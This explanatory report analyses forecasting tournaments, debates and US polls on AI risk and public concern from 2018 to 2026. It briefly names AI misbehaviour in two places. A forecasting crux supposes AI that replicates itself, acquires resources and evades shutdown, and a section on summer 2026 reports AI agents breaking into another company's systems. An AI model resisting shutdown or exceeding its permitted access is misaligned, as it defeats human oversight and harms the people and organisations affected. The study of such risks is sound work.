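The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the LEAP panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, including AI researchers and people who study other threats to humanity. They forecast short-term events and the chance that AI, nuclear war or disease would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

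*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to persuade each other.

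AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI after four months of discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their median forecasts. AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of human extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the discussion did not materially change either group's views.

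Karger and colleagues would find the stalemate puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They would find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do without being caught when nobody will check a forecast for decades. But the stalemate alone does not prove bias, since two people can both listen carefully and still disagree about how strongly the same argument supports a conclusion.

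Critics suspected that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent advances were hype. He was unprepared to argue with them. The forecaster Damien Laird noticed that team discussions dwindled over the months. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that two months was long enough for anyone to absorb an unfamiliar argument about extinction while also debating a dozen other questions.

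### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI: whether AI systems would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and how they would score on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

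| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median year for the gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The medal was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', so the result was a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the pace of AI.

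The experts had no such advantage in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Expecting rapid technical change had helped forecasters in the other field but misled them in this one, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended current trends.

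The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold distinctive views about extinction. The forecasting record so far is therefore little help in choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The check compares those forecasts with later events, so it cannot show whether a superforecaster who had given the medal a 2% chance changed their mind about AI risk after it was won.

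### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring their views closer.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters. For the "concerned" group, they wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates for this group, and others came from a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists.

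The sceptics read an introduction to the case for concern and could question AI risk specialists in three seminars. Participants from both camps argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end |
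|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their average fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they would have seen without joining the project. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

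Some narrowing was likely even without the debate, because Rosenberg and colleagues had picked people with extreme views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Comparing the participants with 22 similar people who had not taken part would have shown how much of the five-point fall came from the debate.

The two camps seem to have mostly understood each other's arguments. When the researchers asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side, opponents' summaries largely matched supporters'. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed an exception. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this out of their summary of the concerned position, although they themselves argued that extinction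 would require many things to go wrong. A disagreement about which outcome needs special explanation could account for much of the 200-fold gap between the camps. Eight weeks of discussion had apparently not made this disagreement clear to the sceptics.

The two camps' long-run forecasts were closer than their headline estimates. Both put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. They disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned participants expected this by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

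Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to broader habits of thought. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents.

One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned relied on theory because their position required it: anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a poor guide. Another agreed, but wrote that when a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. His point assumes that those records are relevant to events decades away, and the institute's 2025 check gives no support for that.

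### The news that would move each camp

The collaboration's main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. The answer to a good crux has to both matter and be uncertain.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out at her present one:

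0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

Her estimate will move by either 8 points or 4.3 points, a probability-weighted average of 5.6 points. If she had thought the discovery only 1% likely, the same rise to 28% would have added almost nothing to that average. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this calculation because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

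Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median answers for six of these cruxes. Each median comes from a separate set of answers, so the rows do not balance as Alice's numbers do.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no |
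|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
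| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

The most informative question resolving by 2030, for both sceptics and concerned participants, was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would react to a change of mind among superforecasters, and concerned participants to one among AI safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a respected colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than that they would defer to elites, although the result looks like deference.

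Of all the questions, the one about evaluators would be expected to bring the two camps closest together, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of that would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate if years passed and nobody found these abilities. If evaluators did find them, the typical pair would end up further apart, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise by many more percentage points than the sceptic's.

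Progress in mathematics would hardly have changed either camp's estimate of the risk, though the sceptics thought such progress more likely than the concerned did. A result such as GPT-6 Astra's on FrontierMath can therefore surprise people without changing how dangerous they think AI is. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 showed a similar separation between forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and estimates of its danger.

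A sceptic's low starting probability limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The effects in the sceptics' columns are therefore small partly because the sceptics started with such low probabilities.

All but one of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so none of those can be answered "no" yet. A "yes" could come sooner, but the conditions are strict. For example, an incident in which an AI system escaped its restrictions would not settle the question about evaluators, because the evaluators would have to conclude that models had all three abilities outside a test environment. The question about superforecasters depends on what they forecast in 2030 itself.

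The published estimates from the 22 participants end in May 2023, so they can't show whether anyone has changed their estimate since. Superforecasters in LEAP raised their forecasts of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't show whether they now think extinction is more likely.

### An hour's talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, one of the five researchers named in the crux question, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He presented his case for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

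People's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to 60–80%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (54 of 89) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

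| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense if the arguments were new to newcomers and others had already taken them into account. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, so people who had just been persuaded might have felt that they had known very little before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers at all, so the reversal in the last row may be due to chance.

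The study had no comparison group, so some or all of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice in one evening rather than from the arguments. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even in an anonymous poll. Others left without completing the second survey, and nobody contacted the audience weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

The Harvard audience moved six points in an hour, while the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration moved 0.02 points in eight weeks, but the groups were too different for this to show that a lecture persuades better than a long debate. The audience had chosen to attend and started at around 50%, where a modest shift in the odds produces a large change in percentage points. The sceptics were included because they still gave very low estimates after hearing arguments for concern in the tournament.

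### Randomised experiments with the public

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits.

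Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried considerably more about present harms than about extinction.

That is good evidence against distraction among individual readers, but weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. A survey respondent can call two dangers serious without choosing between them, whereas a legislative committee has limited time, and the more of it goes to extinction, the less is left for biased hiring software. To test for that kind of distraction, researchers would have to study what editors print and what legislators debate.

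*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, reports a 2024 experiment that tested the effect of expert forecasts on about 2,400 American adults. One group read that experts expected AI capable of transforming the economy by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060, while a comparison group got no date. The early dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but did not noticeably change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government measures such as retraining.

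Readers may have doubted the forecasts because they remembered confident predictions about technology that failed. Or they may have believed the forecasts but seen no reason to change their politics. Either way, the result gives reason to doubt that the public will adopt experts' timelines as soon as it hears them.

Both experiments used a short text and collected answers minutes after people read it, so they don't show how long an effect lasts. Longer, more personal exchanges can have lasting effects on opinions about other subjects. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk to a chatbot. In the treatment group, the chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, which a headline about AI cannot do. That group's belief fell by about a fifth on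 average, and the effect was still there two months later.

### ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses an event that researchers did not arrange and that exposed some people but not others, more or less by chance. The release of ChatGPT looks like a promising case because few people outside OpenAI expected it.

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues compared two large surveys of the Swiss population, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after. The share of people who found the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%.

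This before-and-after comparison has no unexposed control group. Swiss people who never used ChatGPT still read about it, and the same months brought public warnings from AI researchers and heavy advertising. The surveys can show that acceptance fell over the period, but not how far it would have fallen without ChatGPT's release.

A stronger design would compare places. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, and economists have used the block to study programmers' output. A study of opinion could likewise compare Italians with their neighbours, but the results would be harder to interpret because the ban was itself news about the dangers of AI, and Italians could still reach ChatGPT through software that disguised their location.

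### How small effects can add up

A single headline may move opinion very little even if years of headlines have moved it a great deal. Suppose each article a person reads about AI raises their concern by 1 point on a scale of 100, and a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades before the next article. If e is the effect of one article and f the share that fades, the total eventually levels off at:

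total effect = e / f

The total reaches 10 points if a tenth of the effect fades between articles, but only 2 if half does. Measuring opinion straight after one article gives the same 1-point effect in both cases, so it can't show whether the effect lasts. Estimating f, the fraction that fades, requires a second interview weeks later.

The comparison group has also been hearing about AI for years. Someone who joins an experiment in 2026 has seen hundreds of headlines about AI and has probably used a chatbot, so the experiment measures the effect of only one more message. The first hundred may have had a much larger effect. At Harvard, the opinions of people who had heard only a little about the risk changed four times as much as those of people who had heard a great deal.

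An experiment can also change opinions without changing the average. If a demonstration of an AI doctor lowers concern by five points among half its viewers and raises it by five points among the other half, the average change is zero.

Experiments also leave out much of how people usually form views about AI. Participants read what researchers give them instead of choosing their own sources. Few studies let people use a model for months on work they know well, where they can judge its mistakes for themselves. Studies of isolated strangers cannot show how opinions spread between colleagues. Both the sceptics and the concerned predicted that seeing people they trusted change their minds would influence them more than most events in AI, but they could not see that happen in a debate with opponents.

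## Public opinion polls since 2018

Opinion polls reflect people's reactions to everything that happens between surveys, so the changes they record are more realistic than those in an experiment but harder to explain. Almost all polls that have repeated a question about AI are American. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable data over many years are rare because most surveys cover a single moment.

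Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. The Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University and AP-NORC recruit people at random, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and adjusts the results to match the population. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys and excludes opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. An opt-in poll can still show a change in opinion if its bias stays constant, so YouGov's trends are more trustworthy than its percentages.

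### When the public expects advanced AI

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Respondents gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. AI researchers polled in 2016 had put the date for a 50% chance at 2061.

AI Impacts used a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, reports similar results from a pilot survey that gave other Americans the AI Impacts definition. Technical education also made little difference, since the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave forecasts that overlapped considerably with those of the other respondents and were earlier than the experts'.

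Five years later, the public expected advanced AI even sooner. The Sentience Institute, a research group, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, its median respondent expected AGI in two years and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in five. Yet when Public First, a British polling company, asked Americans about human-level AI, only 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

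These results are hard to reconcile if people have a date in mind. More likely, most respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. Many people also say 50% when they mean they have no idea, which by itself would pull a group's answer towards the 54% of 2018. Some were barely paying attention. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the 2018 report, links failure to pick obvious answers, such as industrial robots as an example of robotics, to signs of inattention in how long respondents took over the survey.

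A later poll also suggests that the early dates were not firm expectations. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said more slowly. Someone who really believed in 2018 that machines would probably outdo people at nearly everything by 2028, or in 2023 that AGI was two years away, should have found progress slower than expected by then.

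The public's early dates for human-level AI are therefore poor evidence that ordinary people foresaw something experts had missed, though they do show that many people find the idea easy to accept. Researchers' dates have moved earlier, but Public First's two polls give no sign that the public's dates are doing the same.

### What the public thinks AI can do now

People have more evidence when they judge AI's present abilities, but these opinions have changed slowly. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Those were the largest changes, and most of the people who changed their answer seem to have moved only to "about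 as well", since the share answering "better" changed little. The share who thought AI better at helping students rose from 26% to 29%, and opinion of its hiring recommendations did not change.

In the same three years, AI systems went from failing most competition mathematics problems to solving research-level ones. Few people can judge such results, and the results have little bearing on whether to trust an AI system to manage a pension. Gallup asked about tasks in which a mistake can do serious harm and for which many people have never tried an AI system. The answers may reflect distrust as much as a low opinion of the technology.

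YouGov has asked about machine intelligence twice a year since January 2021, but its question is about robots. The possible answers, listed in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), include that most robots are already more intelligent than humans and that robots never will be. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is smarter than most people might still pick "never" because they are picturing a machine on an assembly line. Each wave has only about 1,000 respondents, so a four-point change between waves could be due to chance.

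In July 2026 YouGov asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Americans were split, with 33% saying better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. They rated AI higher on factual questions (44% better, 18% worse) than on questions needing creativity (25% better, 37% worse).

Other answers in that poll show how little these comparisons can depend on AI. "Better" led "worse" by 4 points when AI was compared with the average person, by 13 points with Democrats and by 15 with Republicans. Democrats and Republicans cannot both be much worse than the average person, so respondents were apparently using the question to insult the other party. The average college professor did only slightly better against AI than the average person did, with "better" ahead by one point.

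### Concern rose in a single step

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

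| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The whole national rise came in the eight months between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey was in mid-December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release had not yet made people more worried. GPT-4, the two open letters about AI's dangers and heavy news coverage also came during those eight months.

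Every group in the table became more concerned in those months, by 13 to 16 points. If the rise had come from people using chatbots, it should have been larger among the young, who used them most. If politicians had caused it, one party would probably have moved more than the other. Something that reached everyone at once, such as the news coverage, fits better, though Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of the products it was about.

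Roser points out that the 2021 question used different wording. It referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as an example of what they do. This fairly tame description may have kept the 2021 figure a little lower than the later wording would have.

The national figure has barely moved since 2023 because changes in different groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 points among Republicans. It also rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

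Some of the change within groups comes from turnover in their members. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026, almost half of the youngest group, were too young for the first survey in 2021. Turnover matters much less from one year to the next, because only one of the twelve ages between 18 and 29 leaves the group and one enters. Even if every newcomer were concerned and nobody who left had been, the concerned share would rise by only about eight points. It rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, so most of that rise, if it was not sampling error, must have come from young people changing their minds. Turnover is harder to account for in political parties, because people can stop supporting a party if they dislike its position on AI or on anything else.

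### Polls that moved later

Other pollsters found larger changes after 2023.

| Percentage who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| The same, ages 18–29 (Gallup) | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| Think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | – | 44 (April) | 55 (March), 53 (September) |
| Are concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 46 (April) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | – |
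| Are more concerned than excited (Pew) | 52 | 50 | 52 |

Gallup and YouGov both found that worry about AI fell after 2023 and then rose again, a pattern that Pew's series hardly shows. One reason may be that people who are already more concerned than excited give Pew the same answer even if they become more worried.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. Quinnipiac offers only more good or more harm, although people can decline to choose. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share giving no opinion fell from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. In net terms, about two-thirds of the 11-point rise in expected harm came from people who previously had no opinion, and a third from people who had expected more good.

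The answer options a poll offers change the apparent number of enthusiasts even more. In 2026, 9% of Americans were positive about AI according to both Pew and Gallup, 34% according to Quinnipiac, and 42% in an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, where people could only call AI good or bad for society. Roser shows that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys he compared, so that result doesn't depend on the wording.

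The series also differ in timing. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Pew's figures for 2024 and 2025 show no increase, and the share seeing AI as harmful in Gallup's series reached a low in 2025. YouGov's panel is opt-in and its question is about future effects, but neither fact obviously explains a 13-point rise in six months. Because the other two series stayed flat or fell, it is safer to wait for another wave of polling before looking for a cause.

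The evidence for the change among young adults is stronger, because the change appears in several random samples. They were the age group least concerned about AI in Pew's 2023 survey, but by 2026 a majority were more concerned than excited. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health.

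In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life a few months later, older adults were more concerned than younger ones. Concern about extinction and concern about AI in daily life are evidently separate opinions, and "worried about AI" is too vague to describe either very well.

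### Does using AI make people more comfortable with it?

Use of AI has grown quickly. Quinnipiac found that 37% of Americans had used AI tools to research a topic in April 2025 and 51% in March 2026. *Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* (Tynes, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that about half of adults now use chatbots, up from roughly a third two years earlier. Pew's national figure for concern neither fell nor rose, though it should have changed if using AI reassured or alarmed people.

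In polls, AI users have been both more optimistic and more worried about AI than other people. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share in the whole population. But in April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. These findings are compatible, because someone can expect large benefits and also a small chance of disaster. People who took up AI tools within months of ChatGPT's release probably also differed from those who use them today.

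Quinnipiac's results for self-rated knowledge are similar. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 44% were at least somewhat excited. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 12%. Knowing more about AI seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds, though people who care about the subject would also be more likely to learn about it.

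Americans' trust in AI has not risen with their use of it. The share who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes the October 2026 poll, in which 57% called AI bad for society but 50% said it was good for them personally. People can find the tools useful and still dislike where AI is taking the country, so rising use is a poor guide to which way opinion will go.

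### Jobs and trust in companies

Fear of job losses has risen alongside negative views of AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who said AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who expected it to do harm in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In Gallup's polls, the share expecting job losses rose from 73% to 79% over the year in which its measure of harm rose from 31% to 39%.

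Pew's national figures show a weaker connection between expecting job losses and being concerned about AI. The share of respondents expecting job losses rose seven points between 2024 and 2026, but the share who were concerned rose only one point. The connection is clearer when the population is divided into groups.

| Change from 2024 to 2026, in points | AI will lead to fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
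|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +17 | +10 |
| Ages 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| Ages 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| Ages 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| Ages 50–64 | +3 | −9 |
| Republicans | −2 | −6 |

The groups that became most pessimistic about jobs generally also became most concerned about AI overall. This makes pessimism about jobs a more likely explanation for the growing concern than personal use of AI, but there are only six groups and they overlap, since many young adults are Democrats. Causation could also run the other way, since people who come to dislike AI may be more willing to believe bad predictions about it.

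Two findings count against the job explanation. In YouGov's polls, the share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, even as more people expected AI to harm society. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May 2026 younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses, whereas Pew and Quinnipiac found them more likely. The CBS poll used YouGov's panel, so the difference may come from the sample.

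People worry much more about AI's effect on the labour market than on their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. That is less than half the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, so most of the pessimism does not come from workers who feel personally threatened.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such distrust can help explain why opinion of AI is negative, but it can explain why opinion has become more negative only if distrust has grown. Gallup found that it has grown somewhat, with the share of people who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly falling from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026. Among young adults it fell from 30% to 20%, and their opinion of AI worsened most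 in the same year.

The timing suggests that distrust contributed, but it cannot account for the whole pattern. Trust was higher in 2026 than in 2023, yet the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good was about the same in both years. Republicans' trust in business fell the most of any political group, from 41% to 35%, but Republicans have become less concerned about AI since 2023.

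### How the parties drew apart

Concern rose suddenly in 2023 by almost the same amount among Republicans and Democrats, so party cues can't explain that rise. They are a more plausible explanation for the changes since. Among liberal Democrats, the share more concerned than excited rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderates in either party. This is close to what Zaller's theory predicts, since people with strong political views usually pay the most attention to what their leaders say.

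By autumn 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed on almost every measure. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the October Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. Three years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats on Pew's measure.

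It is less clear which cues people were following. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. Large majorities of both parties' supporters wanted the government to keep AI under human control, so they differ more over how worrying AI is than over whether the government should do this.

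Democrats may have reacted mainly to President Trump, who favours fast development. Their concern began to rise between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, when he returned to office. But Republican concern had already started to fall by 2024. Alternatively, each side may have responded to events according to its existing values rather than to cues from party leaders. Democrats, for example, may have been more troubled by companies replacing workers. To tell the explanations apart, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after their party's leaders took a clear position.

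### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's computer systems, and in September several AI leaders called for slower development. These events are a useful test of whether events change public opinion, because the news reached most of the public and polls exist from before and after. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown.

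The effect on general opinion looks small. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it first asked the question in March. With about 1,300 respondents in each poll, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

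Quinnipiac's question about daily life may not have been a good way to detect a reaction, because an AI system attacking a company's servers doesn't change whether a chatbot is useful for homework. The September poll also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but this question was asked only after the events, so the result can't show whether concern changed. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which was the danger in the news.

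Most people who wanted AI to slow down in September 2026 may have wanted it before the incidents. Quinnipiac found that month that 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% favoured slowing it down. Support for slowing AI was already widespread in April 2023, three years before the incidents, when between 57% and 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI development, depending on the poll and the wording. The questions differ too much to compare the results exactly.

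### Extinction and salience

Americans' answers about extinction from AI vary with what the question asks, since people can be concerned about the possibility without thinking it likely. In 2026, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 33% saw a high risk that it would cause extinction, and 27% of registered voters thought extinction through AI was likely.

Smaller changes in wording can make no difference. In April 2023, after critics complained that its first poll had primed people to be afraid, YouGov changed the order of the questions, let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed eight other dangers alongside AI. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov also randomly assigned people to three versions of its question on a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned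 technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

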